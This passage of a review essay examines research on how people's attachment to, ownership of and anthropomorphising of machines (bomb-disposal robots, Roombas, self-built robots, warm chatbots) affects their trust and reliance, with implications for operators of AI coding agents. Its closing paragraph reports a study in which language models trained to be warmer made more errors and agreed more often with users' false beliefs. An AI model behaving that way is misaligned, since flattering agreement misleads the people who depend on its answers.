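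The best-known story of mourning concerns a robot called Scooby-Doo. Ted Bogosh, who ran a robot repair shop near Baghdad for the Marines, told Garreau that a bomb-disposal technician brought in its remains in a small box. The man was upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back instead of a new robot. Rothstein reported in *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots* that the chief executive of iRobot told a similar story at a technology conference and said the robot had completed 35 missions. His company sold robots to the military at the time, so he had a commercial reason to tell it.

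If the figure is right, Scooby-Doo's crew sent it towards bombs at least 35 times, however fond of it they were. Most stories of soldiers mourning a robot also begin with someone putting the robot in danger, so they are poor evidence that attachment keeps robots out of use. Some crews may still have held robots back out of affection, but those robots would have survived, and nobody would have told stories about their loss.

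A real effect might be less dramatic than a refusal to send the robot. For example, a crew might keep its favourite for easier jobs, or an operator might walk out too soon to retrieve a stuck one. It is unclear from Carpenter's interviews whether either happened.

### How much the interviews can establish

Carpenter found most of her participants through other participants, and she notes that nobody knows how typical they were of bomb-disposal personnel. In her recruiting messages, she asked for people to talk about working with robots, which may have attracted those with the most to say. She also reports patterns without saying how many of the 23 participants named a robot, felt loss or distrusted a machine.

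The finding that danger to a robot didn't affect decisions needs particular caution. The 12 prepared interview questions included one about how participants felt about the robot they had worked with longest, but none about whether they had ever hesitated to send a robot in. Carpenter raised that in follow-up questions, but she doesn't say with how many people.

The operators also belonged to a profession that values detachment. Marcus, an Air Force sergeant, said people in his line of work "overly compartmentalize" and that he tended to feel stress only after a job. An operator who said he had held back a robot out of affection would be admitting that he had put a colleague at risk. The participants talked about pet names and sadness, so they weren't hiding all their feelings, but those admissions were much less damaging.

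Even an honest operator might be wrong about this, because people often can't tell what influenced a decision they made under stress months or years earlier. Carpenter couldn't watch missions, and she had no records of when crews sent a robot, how long they waited or what went wrong. The interviews are good evidence of what operators felt and what they said about trust. They contain only recollections about reliance, and no measure of how accurately anyone judged a robot.

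### Owners of robot vacuum cleaners

Owners of robot vacuum cleaners have no professional reason to seem detached. For *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 Roomba owners by phone or email. The researchers found participants through an online forum and chose people who had already expressed strong ties to the robot. Eighteen felt that their Roomba had intentions, feelings and unique characteristics, and three listed theirs as a family member. According to Carpenter, just over two-thirds had named theirs.

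These owners knew the robot's faults well because it regularly got stuck under chairs or trapped in the bathroom. They said they worried about it and felt sorry for it instead of complaining. Some watched it work for entertainment, and some rescued it when it got into trouble. Three picked up small objects from the floor that could harm it. One man who owned several cleaning robots called one Roomba crazy and another refined, although he knew they ran the same or nearly the same software.

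Their affection seems to have made them more tolerant of failures without making them less aware of those failures. It may even have led them to monitor the robot more closely than someone who saw it as just an appliance. This differs from overtrust, although the two could easily look the same in a satisfaction survey, since an owner may say she is very happy with her Roomba while knowing she will have to rescue it that afternoon.

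Rescuing a vacuum cleaner takes little effort, but the same tolerance might do much more harm with a machine whose failures hurt people. The cause of the tolerance is also unclear because Sung and colleagues studied enthusiasts. Affection may have made these owners tolerant, or people who couldn't tolerate the faults may have given up on the robot and never joined the forum. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to decide who gets close to which machine, as they can in a laboratory minefield game with self-built robots.

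## Experiments on building, owning and adjusting a machine

The Roomba enthusiasts had chosen their robots, but experimenters have randomly assigned people either to build an object or to receive it ready-made. The objects were storage boxes, folded paper and small robots. In related experiments, people adjusted an algorithm's forecasts or corrected its mistakes, which is closer to what the operator of an AI agent does.

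### What people pay for their own work

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, recruited 52 people at an American university. Some assembled a plain black IKEA storage box, while others were given a finished one to inspect. Everyone then bid for the box. The experimenters said they would draw a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at that price. This rule encourages honest bids, because a bid affects whether someone buys the box but not what they pay for it. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the others. They couldn't customise the box, so a better fit with their tastes can't explain why they valued it more.

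In a second experiment, people folded an origami frog or crane and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Other people offered 5 cents for the same objects, and 27 cents for origami by experts. To test whether builders knew that others would value their work less, Norton and his co-authors had 14 more students fold cranes and predict what the average student would bid. The students bid 19 cents and expected others to bid 21 cents.

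This small test is the closest the experiments come to measuring calibration, because the students were predicting a fact about the world. If outsiders would again have offered about 5 cents, the prediction was four times too high. The bids alone are much weaker evidence about accuracy, since someone can pay extra for a box she built and still know that it wobbles.

The third experiment gave 118 students small Lego sets. They worked in pairs, and each student bid on both their own set and their partner's:

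| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received the set already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it standing bid reliably more for their own. The endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because they own it, explains this poorly. It predicts a gap for the ready-made sets too, but that gap was only 6 cents and could easily be due to chance. The idea that people justify effort by valuing what they worked for also fits poorly. The students who took their sets apart had done the most work and handled the pieces longest, yet they bid about half as much as the students who stopped after building.

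In the last experiment, 39 people began assembling an IKEA storage box, but the experimenters stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, and those who were stopped bid $0.59. This shows the effect of interruption, which may differ from that of failure, since nobody failed through lack of skill. The bids also varied between experiments, with people who built an IKEA storage box bidding nearly twice as much in this one as in the first.

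If the same pattern holds for AI agents, an operator who configures an agent that plainly doesn't work is unlikely to overvalue it. She is more likely to overvalue an agent that runs smoothly but makes errors she can't see, because setting it up will feel like a success. Norton and colleagues left open whether the effect extends to expensive things, though they expected it would. They suggested that a homeowner who lays a brick path may think it adds far more to the price of the house than buyers do.

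### How large the effect is

Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies of how effort affects the value people place on a product. The average effect was 0.57 standard deviations. If valuations follow a bell curve, this means that the average maker values the product more than about 72% of non-makers do. (Some of the studies compared two kinds of making, so the translation is rough.)

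The true effect is probably smaller. Several tests suggested that studies with weak results were missing from the literature, possibly because researchers or journals tended not to publish them. A standard correction that estimates the missing results lowered the average effect to 0.38. At that size, the average maker would value the product more than about 65% of non-makers do.

The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain. The effect was 0.63 for digital products that people customised and 0.29 for those they put together without customising, though the data for the latter were compatible with no effect. A coding agent with instructions written by its operator belongs in the customised group, but the evidence on software is mixed. Pelled describes an experiment by Fink and Geldman (2017) in which people who built a program would pay no more for it than people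 who hadn't, and people who had to design it themselves would pay less.

Pelled also found that the effect on value tended to be larger in studies where making something produced a stronger feeling of ownership, but not in those where it produced more liking. Pelled suggests that effort may work mainly by making people feel that a thing is theirs, which would make the IKEA effect a form of the endowment effect. This is far from settled, because only 13 studies measured ownership and they differed in many other ways. If Pelled is right, a manager could create some of the bias just by telling an employee that an agent is now "hers", before she has done any work on it.

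However, owners who value a good more highly don't necessarily think it performs better. In the investment experiment by Hartzmark and colleagues, owners overreacted to both good and bad news about their goods. Pelled's analysis covers value, liking, mood, self-image and feelings of ownership, but not reliance or error detection.

### Self-built robots

Groom and colleagues (2009) came close to isolating the feeling of having made a machine. Their 56 participants each assembled a robot, shaped like either a person or a car, and then used it in a minefield game. The experimenters told half of them that someone else had built the robot they were using. Both groups had learned the same things from assembling a robot, and differed only in whose work they believed they were using.

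People who believed they had built the robot saw more of themselves in it and minded its destruction more. Knowledge of the machine can't explain this, so the result is better evidence about feelings of ownership than any comparison between builders and strangers. But some of the reported statistics are too favourable. One result, F(1,52) = 4.02, is reported as p < .01, but the correct value is about .05, which means a difference at least that large would appear in about one experiment in 20 even if the belief had no effect. The questionnaire also included an "integrity" index, with items such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", but these measure only stated trust.

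In a later experiment, Yuan Sun and S. Shyam Sundar had 80 students either set up a tabletop robot themselves or watch a researcher do it. According to Penn State's *Some assembly required to boost robot ratings*, the students then spent five to ten minutes getting the robot to say greetings and dance. Those who had fitted the battery and set up the software tended to rate the robot more highly, because they felt more ownership and accomplishment. But those who found the set-up too difficult rated both the robot and the interaction lower.

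This makes the effect of configuring an AI agent hard to predict, because the work is usually both satisfying and frustrating. Sundar advised manufacturers to let customers keep customising their robots long after set-up, to sustain their sense of ownership. That is sensible advice for selling robots, but if a machine's mistakes matter, one would first want to know whether the higher ratings were deserved. A robot that greets people and dances gives its users little opportunity to find out.

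Building a machine may also make people more inclined to see things from its point of view. In *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had 40 people spend about 45 minutes assembling a dog-shaped Lego robot. Empathy with the robot, scored from 12 to 60 on a questionnaire, rose from 34.9 before assembly to 38.4 after. Most of the increase came from items about imagining the robot's perspective. Scores on items about emotional reactions, such as feeling anxious if something happened to the robot, rose too little to rule out chance.

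Half of the participants built a robot with a partner, and the other half built one alone. Norton and colleagues had speculated that joint projects might weaken the effect of labour by spreading ownership across several people, but empathy rose by a similar amount in both groups. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The experiment also had no group that spent 45 minutes with a finished robot, and the builders operated their robot for a few minutes before they answered the second questionnaire. Time spent with the robot, or the fun of seeing it move, could therefore explain the increase in empathy.

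### Attachment and performance

*Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (You and Robert, 2017) describes an experiment on whether attachment helps people do a job. Each of the 57 teams had two people and two remote-controlled Lego robots, and had to use the robots to carry five water bottles past a row of obstacles. In some teams, each person first built the head of their own robot, which took about eight and a half minutes. Some teams also chose a name, wore basketball jerseys, and dressed their robots in baby clothes with the university's name on them.

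Teams that built their robots finished no faster than the others (r = .00 between building and finishing time), even though building made people more attached to their robots (r = .31) and the more attached teams finished faster (r = −.32 between attachment and time). If building had helped only through attachment, as You and Robert's statistical model implies, the builders should have finished about 10 seconds sooner, in a task that took 259 seconds on average. A sample of 57 teams is too small to exclude an advantage of that size.

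Attachment and speed might go together for at least two other reasons. The researchers showed each team its time before asking how attached its members felt, so doing well may have made people fonder of their robots. Team spirit could also have contributed to both. Teams with names and jerseys were more attached and, judging from the published correlations, about 33 seconds faster. Among teams treated alike in this respect, the correlation between attachment and time shrinks to about −.21, which could be due to chance.

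Faster performance, even if attachment caused it, would not show that the teams trusted their robots accurately, because the participants steered every movement themselves, much as bomb-disposal operators do, and had no advice to accept or reject. The experiment is evidence against the fear that affection for a machine must get in the way of using it. The teams were competing for a cash prize, and those that were fond of their robots did at least as well as the rest.

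### When people may adjust a forecast

People often avoid using an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether letting people modify an algorithm's forecasts reduces this aversion. In three studies, participants could earn money by making good forecasts, and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

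An invented example shows how a small amount of control can improve accuracy even if people use it badly. Suppose the algorithm misses by 10 points on average and a person by 20. If 40% of people choose the algorithm when they can't change its forecasts, the average error is 16 points. If letting them adjust each forecast by up to 2 points persuades 70% to choose it, the average error falls to 14.4 points, even if every adjustment makes the forecast 2 points worse. Accuracy improves because more people use the better forecaster, and the limit on adjustments keeps them from undoing that gain.

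The remedy works because the algorithm forecasts better than the people do. If it had been worse, the appeal of control would have led them to rely on worse forecasts. The experiment therefore shows that control increases reliance, which improves calibration when people start out relying too little. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists control over outputs among the known remedies for algorithm aversion. For a programmer who already approves 96% of her agent's recommendations, the risk is relying too much, and more control might increase that risk.

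### When people must correct mistakes

Correcting a machine can reduce people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a computer had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and deliberately included an error in 18 of the photographs. In half of the conditions, participants had to fix each error by deleting or drawing boxes, and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. In the other half, participants only marked each photograph as right or wrong.

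The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, although the overall number of errors was the same for everyone. The researchers had expected trust to rise if the system seemed to improve in response. For some participants, its accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last, and most noticed the improvement, but correcting the system still lowered their trust.

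Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have to repair them. If approving a correct photograph takes 5 seconds and fixing a faulty one takes 15, the 20% of photographs with errors would take up 43% of the participants' time. In the tally model of trust, this amounts to giving failures extra weight. In this experiment, hands-on work made participants distrust the system even though they had a complete record of its successes and failures.

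The evidence has since weakened. The 2020 experiment changed two things at once, because the people who made corrections also believed the system was learning from them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), the same researchers separated the two by adding groups that made corrections without this belief, or held the belief without making corrections. Among the 107 participants, believing the system was learning made no detectable difference. Making corrections had no significant effect on trust either, although the abstract says it lowered trust.

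The effect on perceived accuracy was borderline. The paper reports a p-value of .050, but its test statistic corresponds to about .057. People who made corrections were more likely to say that the system had got worse over time, though its accuracy had stayed at 80%. The experiment reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it was only partly a new test. It remains plausible that correcting errors makes people more suspicious, but the evidence comes mostly from one experiment.

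Two further experiments in the 2026 paper used passages from history and computer science textbooks instead of faces. The system guessed the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace these words with ones they considered more relevant, which is partly a matter of opinion. Being able to do this had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy among either the 144 crowd workers or the 94 students. Honeycutt and colleagues think that adjusting a system towards one's own view feels different from correcting its obvious mistakes. They may be right, but the face and text tasks also differed in other ways.

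Participants in all groups, including those who gave no feedback, also came to believe that the text system was improving, although its accuracy never changed. An operator can therefore feel that an agent is getting better under her guidance when she has only become used to how it works.

### Why both results can be true

Someone can think less of a machine and still use it more. The forecasting studies measured reliance by recording which forecasts people chose, while the photograph experiments measured what people said about a system they could not reject.

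The programmer can reasonably have a low opinion of the agent and still use it. Suppose she gets 88% of database scripts right when she writes them herself, and repairing the agent's mistakes has convinced her that it gets only 85% right. If she had to run its scripts unchanged, she would do better to write her own. But if she can find and fix a third of the faulty scripts, 90% will be right, so it makes sense to use the agent.

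The work also feels different because the forecasting studies let people change an answer if they disagreed with it, while the photograph experiments required them to correct every mistake, and the mistakes were obvious. Honeycutt and colleagues note that optional feedback, which most real systems use, might affect trust differently.

An operator of a coding agent adjusts it to her preferences when she rewrites its standing instructions, and corrects it when she repairs a broken script. Repairs may keep her sceptical, but they become rarer as the agent improves, while her sense of having shaped it remains. She could then trust a good agent more than she should, particularly if its remaining errors are hard to see.

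### Assistants that people configure themselves

Recent studies of chatbots suggest that people trust an assistant more after customising it. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) reports that some people called their customised AI more reliable and trustworthy because they could set its preferences and boundaries. The paper warns that this trust may not reflect better performance: "A better-behaved system is not necessarily a more accurate one." People who ask for a warmer and more confident tone may later mistake that tone for reliability.

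Customising can improve an assistant. If a programmer tells her agent never to touch the customer database without a backup, and it obeys, she has good reason to worry less about losing records, but not to think that its scripts contain fewer bugs. Her trust should rise only for the function she changed, which Lee and See call specificity.

In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people set a chatbot's personality for several tasks. Their trust in it afterwards averaged 3.85, while their general trust in automation beforehand had averaged 3.57. The paper concludes that interacting with the chatbot increased trust, but the two figures measure different things, and people may trust a pleasant chatbot more than automation in general whether or not they configured it. An earlier experiment by Wald and colleagues, as summarised by Tsumura and Yamada, found that customising a chatbot had no direct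 effect on trust but could affect it indirectly if people came to see the chatbot as more human.

Users may also overestimate how special their assistant is. Several people in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) felt that they had adapted an AI to themselves so thoroughly that it had become "their AI". The paper describes their methods as similar, and raises the question of how people would feel if they knew. If many operators configure the same model in much the same way, the failures one of them meets can help the rest calibrate their trust. An operator who believes her assistant is unlike any other has a reason to ignore that evidence.

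Feeling ownership of an assistant is also different from feeling ownership of its work. Using AI often weakens people's sense that the work is theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI writing help lowered people's sense of owning their text by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and personalising the help restored 0.43 points. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts. A programmer might therefore feel that she owns an agent but not the scripts it writes.

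Feeling that a script is hers could affect how well a programmer checks it. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them than of goals they had written themselves, and did less to pursue them. The loss of ownership accounted for 32% of the difference in action. By analogy, a programmer who feels that a script is hers might be more willing to test it, but she might also be slower to see its faults, as the people who folded origami were slow to see that nobody would want it.

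### Do makers miss more errors?

Few experiments in which people build a machine measure whether the builders overlook its faults. Prices, ratings and attachment scales are quicker to collect, and the researchers mostly wanted to know how to make products or robots more appealing.

Honeycutt and colleagues had most of what such a test requires, because they knew which 18 photographs contained errors and recorded whether each participant recognised them. But they used these records only to exclude four participants who were too inaccurate, and didn't report whether the people who made corrections recognised more errors than the others. The comparison might have shown little anyway, because a missing box around a face is easy to notice. A useful test needs errors that only a careful person finds, like the planted faults in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

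Groom's deception would suit this purpose well. Experimenters could have every participant configure a coding agent and then supervise it, but tell half of them that the agent was a colleague's. Since both halves would know their agents equally well, a difference in the faults they caught would be due to the feeling of ownership.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Participants in the coding experiment resolved about 40% of the planted faults that had passed the automatic checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30%, researchers would need about 350 attempts to find a fault in each group. With 28 people per group, as in Groom's study, each person would have to review 13 faulty scripts, and somewhat more in practice, because one person's results tend to be similar. They would also have to review many sound scripts, or they would soon learn to expect a fault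 in every one.

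## Experiments on human-likeness and emotional attachment

An operator can treat a machine like a person whether or not she built it. A programmer may, for example, name her coding agent or prefer one with a friendly tone. Attributing human traits to the agent could affect her in three ways that discussions of anthropomorphism often conflate. She might trust the agent more before she has seen it work, lose trust more slowly after it makes mistakes, or hesitate to switch it off, replace it or report its faults. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, someone may expect a lot from a charming assistant but still stop using it after two bad answers.

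### A self-driving car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter used a script to explain its features and what was about to happen. The rest had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, presented it as female and played the script in a recorded human voice. About six minutes into the second of two drives, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had made the crash practically unavoidable so that everyone would have the same experience.

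On the overall measure of trust, people with Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than people with the unnamed self-driving car. That measure combined eight questionnaire items with two reactions to the crash: the change in heart rate, and how startled the person looked to students watching a video. On the questionnaire alone, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations, which could be due to chance in a study of this size (p = .14). In their reactions to the crash, people with Iris were clearly calmer, by 0.68 standard deviations.

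Waytz and colleagues treat this calm as behavioural evidence of trust. But it is very different from reliance, because the crash gave people no useful choice about whether to take over, and the car made no error for an alert driver to catch. Calm also didn't match stated trust, since people with the unnamed self-driving car reported about one standard deviation more trust than people who drove themselves but were no calmer. The recorded voice may simply have been soothing. The closest thing to a measure of monitoring was the share of time people spent looking away from the simulator, which was under 3% in both self-driving groups.

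The researchers concluded that people trusted Iris more because the car seemed to have a humanlike mind. But they measured this impression by asking how smart the car was and how well it could feel its surroundings, anticipate what would happen next and plan a route. A car with good sensors and maps would deserve high ratings on most of these questions, so the result may partly mean that people trusted a car they thought was capable.

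People also blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed car. Since the other driver was at fault, this leniency made their judgement more accurate. It would have been a mistake if Iris had caused the crash, but the experiment didn't include such a case. Epley told Behavioral Scientist in *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that the research came out of a grant with General Motors, and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would be willing to trust such cars, which is a different question from whether that trust would be justified.

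### How much a human face or voice adds

The average effect of human-likeness on trust seems to be small. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, which compared automation with and without a humanlike face. The face accounted for about 2% of the variation in both people's ratings and behavioural measures such as task performance. With groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a face would score higher than about 61% of those who didn't. A more realistic face raised ratings slightly further but did not change behaviour.

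That average comes from systems much older than today's chatbots. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), a newer meta-analysis, found larger effects when the AI acted as a servant than as a collaborator, and when people interacted with it remotely rather than in person. A coding agent that takes orders through a screen fits both descriptions, so the older average may be too low for it. Human-likeness can also repel people. MacDorman and co-authors combined 72 studies of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at artificial figures that look almost human, and found a large effect of about one standard deviation.

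People sometimes rely less on the system they rate as more trustworthy. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which undergraduates saw the opinions of fictional participants in a text box, beside a stick figure, or beside an animated character. They rated the animated character the most trustworthy but conformed most to the opinions in the text box. In both experiments in *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot's appearance, which ranged from mechanical to human, did not affect how much the statement misled them.

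Some experiments find that human-likeness affects reliance. Pak et al. (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, studied a health app on a phone. According to Carter and colleagues, younger adults trusted and relied on the advice more when it came with a photograph of a young female doctor, but older adults did not. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people identify enemy fighters and civilians in a simulation, and found that they trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. Carter and colleagues reviewed many such studies and judged the effect inconsistent, often small and mostly confined to what people say.

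Carter and colleagues tested whether human-likeness helps people tell good advice from bad, which none of the work above establishes. They tested 98 students and kept 93 in the analysis. Each student classified 96 ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a system called SAM. The advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Some students saw a humanoid robot's face beside the advice, and others saw a camera lens. All of them heard a human voice. Its tone was flat for some students and rose and fell at random for others. For the rest, it rose as if asking a question whenever part of the advice was wrong.

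The table gives the students' sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well people separate good advice from bad:

| Version of SAM | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 |
| Robot face | 3.06 |
| Flat voice | 2.06 |
| Voice that rose and fell at random | 2.16 |
| Voice that rose when advice was wrong | 4.54 |

The students found the random voice more humanlike than the flat one, but they improved only when the tone carried information about errors. This is good evidence that a human manner can improve calibration by helping people recognize when to doubt a system. The size of the improvement is unrealistic, though, because the rising tone perfectly indicated errors, while a real AI system is sometimes confidently wrong. The experiment is also a weak test of faces, since the students didn't rate the robot face as more humanlike than the lens.

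### Trust after errors

Evidence that people forgive humanlike advisers more easily comes mainly from *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when people were more uncertain, an effect de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust after errors as a person might, which suggests that a plain computer could also keep people's trust by responding well to its errors.

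Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate this with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, participants saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and made a final choice. The recommendations were always right at first, then right 67.5% of the time, then 50%, and finally never. Trust fell differently for different advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that any of them was protected from the decline. Because each participant saw all four advisers, there were only about six words per adviser at each level of reliability, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

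When an adviser keeps getting worse, people who lose trust more slowly judge its reliability less accurately. Suppose an adviser gets 6 of 6 answers right, then 4 of 6, then 3 of 6 and then none of 6. An operator who uses the simple tally described earlier, starting from 0.5, ends with trust of 0.54 in an adviser that is now always wrong. If she counts each failure as half a failure, she ends at 0.68. With a stable adviser, the same forgiveness could offset an overreaction to failures. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable the adviser was before they treat trust resilience as evidence of overtrust.

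Other studies disagree about whether people forgive humans more than machines. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), which reports research for the US Air Force, found that robot partners lost more perceived trustworthiness than human partners after letting people down, particularly when the failure was one of ability. By contrast, in the second half of the brain-imaging experiment in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, participants followed bad advice from a human less often than bad advice from a machine. Only 24 people received advice, and both groups did worse at the task than people who received none. Neither study compared a humanlike machine with a plain one.

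In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors* (2025), people reported more recovery of trust after a failure when the AI doctor was humanlike, with an average of 4.03 compared with 3.72. Human-likeness accounted for 1.6% of the variation in their answers, and these self-reports are weak evidence about reliance.

Human-likeness could also make failures more damaging. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* argues that a failure feels more like a betrayal when an AI system seems able to act on its own. In an earlier experiment, Paepcke and Takayama found that people were less disappointed with a robot, and judged it more favourably, when the researchers had set low expectations of its competence. A human face may set high expectations, but experience can correct them. Carter and colleagues describe a study in which novices reported more trust in robots that moved their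 heads like people, but the difference disappeared once they understood what the robots could do.

### Hesitating to strike a robot

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a small insect-like toy robot with a mallet. Each person first watched the robot, which moved around for some and stayed still for others. Some people then read nothing about the robot, while others read one of two descriptions. One said that the robot was called Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. The other said that "this object" had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since.

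People who had read nothing hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds before striking, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who had read about Frank and 6.1 for those who had read about the unnamed object. The difference between the two stories could easily be due to chance, so a history seems to have been enough without a name or personality. The evidence that either story increased hesitation is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested only for longer hesitation. Tests for a difference in either direction would give p-values of about .09.

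The effect was much clearer when the robot had stayed still: people hesitated for 6.5 seconds after reading a story and 2.6 seconds without one. With a moving robot, the gap was only 0.6 seconds and could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the robot's simple movements may have disappointed people who had read the story. A machine in daily use is more like the moving robot, since its operator has seen what it does.

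People who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for the rest. This makes it more likely that sympathy caused some of the delay, and not just worry about breaking something valuable. In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, which Darling and colleagues summarise, people were slower to switch off a robot they had interacted with if it had seemed intelligent, particularly if it had also been agreeable. Worry about breaking something valuable is harder to rule out in that experiment, since an intelligent robot is worth more than a stupid one.

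These experiments measured real behaviour, but they recorded pauses, not refusals to stop a machine that was doing harm. A few seconds' delay could matter in a self-driving car but would hardly matter to a programmer deciding whether to retire an agent. The participants had also never depended on the robot, and their only reason to stop it was the researchers' request. Bomb-disposal crews had good reasons to risk their robots, and they sent even named robots towards bombs. None of the experiments tested whether people put off replacing a familiar machine or kept quiet about its faults.

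### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

Researchers can make a chatbot warmer without changing the content of its answers, which allows a cleaner test than comparing two robots. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. For example, some people read that Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, when the correct answer was Colombia. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words, while the neutral one gave the same information plainly. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

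People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, but warmth had no detectable effect on how much they checked or how many questions they got right. These findings can be compatible because each question had two other wrong options, and someone who would have chosen one of those loses no accuracy by choosing the chatbot's wrong answer instead. Warmth may therefore have mostly swayed people who didn't know the answer. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes. Some checked regardless of the question, and others trusted chatbots by default.

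Yazan and colleagues also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Removing participants who weren't trying is reasonable, but this rule may also have removed some who accept whatever a chatbot tells them.

The same researchers found no such effect of warmth in a larger experiment. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In some conditions the assistant was warm, praising people's questions and using emojis, and in some it used examples from the person's work or hobbies. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Warmth had no detectable effect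 on this decision (p = .61). When the assistant didn't tailor its examples, warmth made people's confidence in the experts fall about 7 points less on a 0 to 100 scale.

The two experiments measured different things. The flood-barrier question had no right answer, so switching answers was evidence of influence but not of overtrust. Participants also had nothing at stake, and they rated even the neutral assistant as fairly warm, which left less room for emojis and praise to have an effect. The experiments suggest that a friendly tone has at most a modest effect on reliance, and that the effect is most likely when people are unsure.

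Expressing uncertainty may have a larger effect on trust. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", lowered people's intention to trust the system and their agreement with its answers. Like warmth, this phrasing sounds human, but it lowers trust instead of raising it. It improves calibration only if the system expresses doubt more often when it is wrong, as SAM did with its rising tone. A system that hedged every answer equally would make people more sceptical of all of them.

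A person's tendency to see minds in machines seems to have little bearing on how much they rely on them. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found correlations of −0.04 to 0.02 between scores on a standard questionnaire about this tendency and reliance on language models that used different dialects. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing the models as companions changed what people thought the models' minds were capable of. Its results also give reason for caution about relying on people to sense when something is wrong. When the system's answer was incorrect, participants were more confident in their own answers, asked fewer follow-up questions and spent 63 seconds on the question instead of 71. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers may have matched people's intuitions.

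Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to give warmer responses. The models' error rates on tasks such as medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the models did as well as before on standard benchmarks. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy causes these declines.

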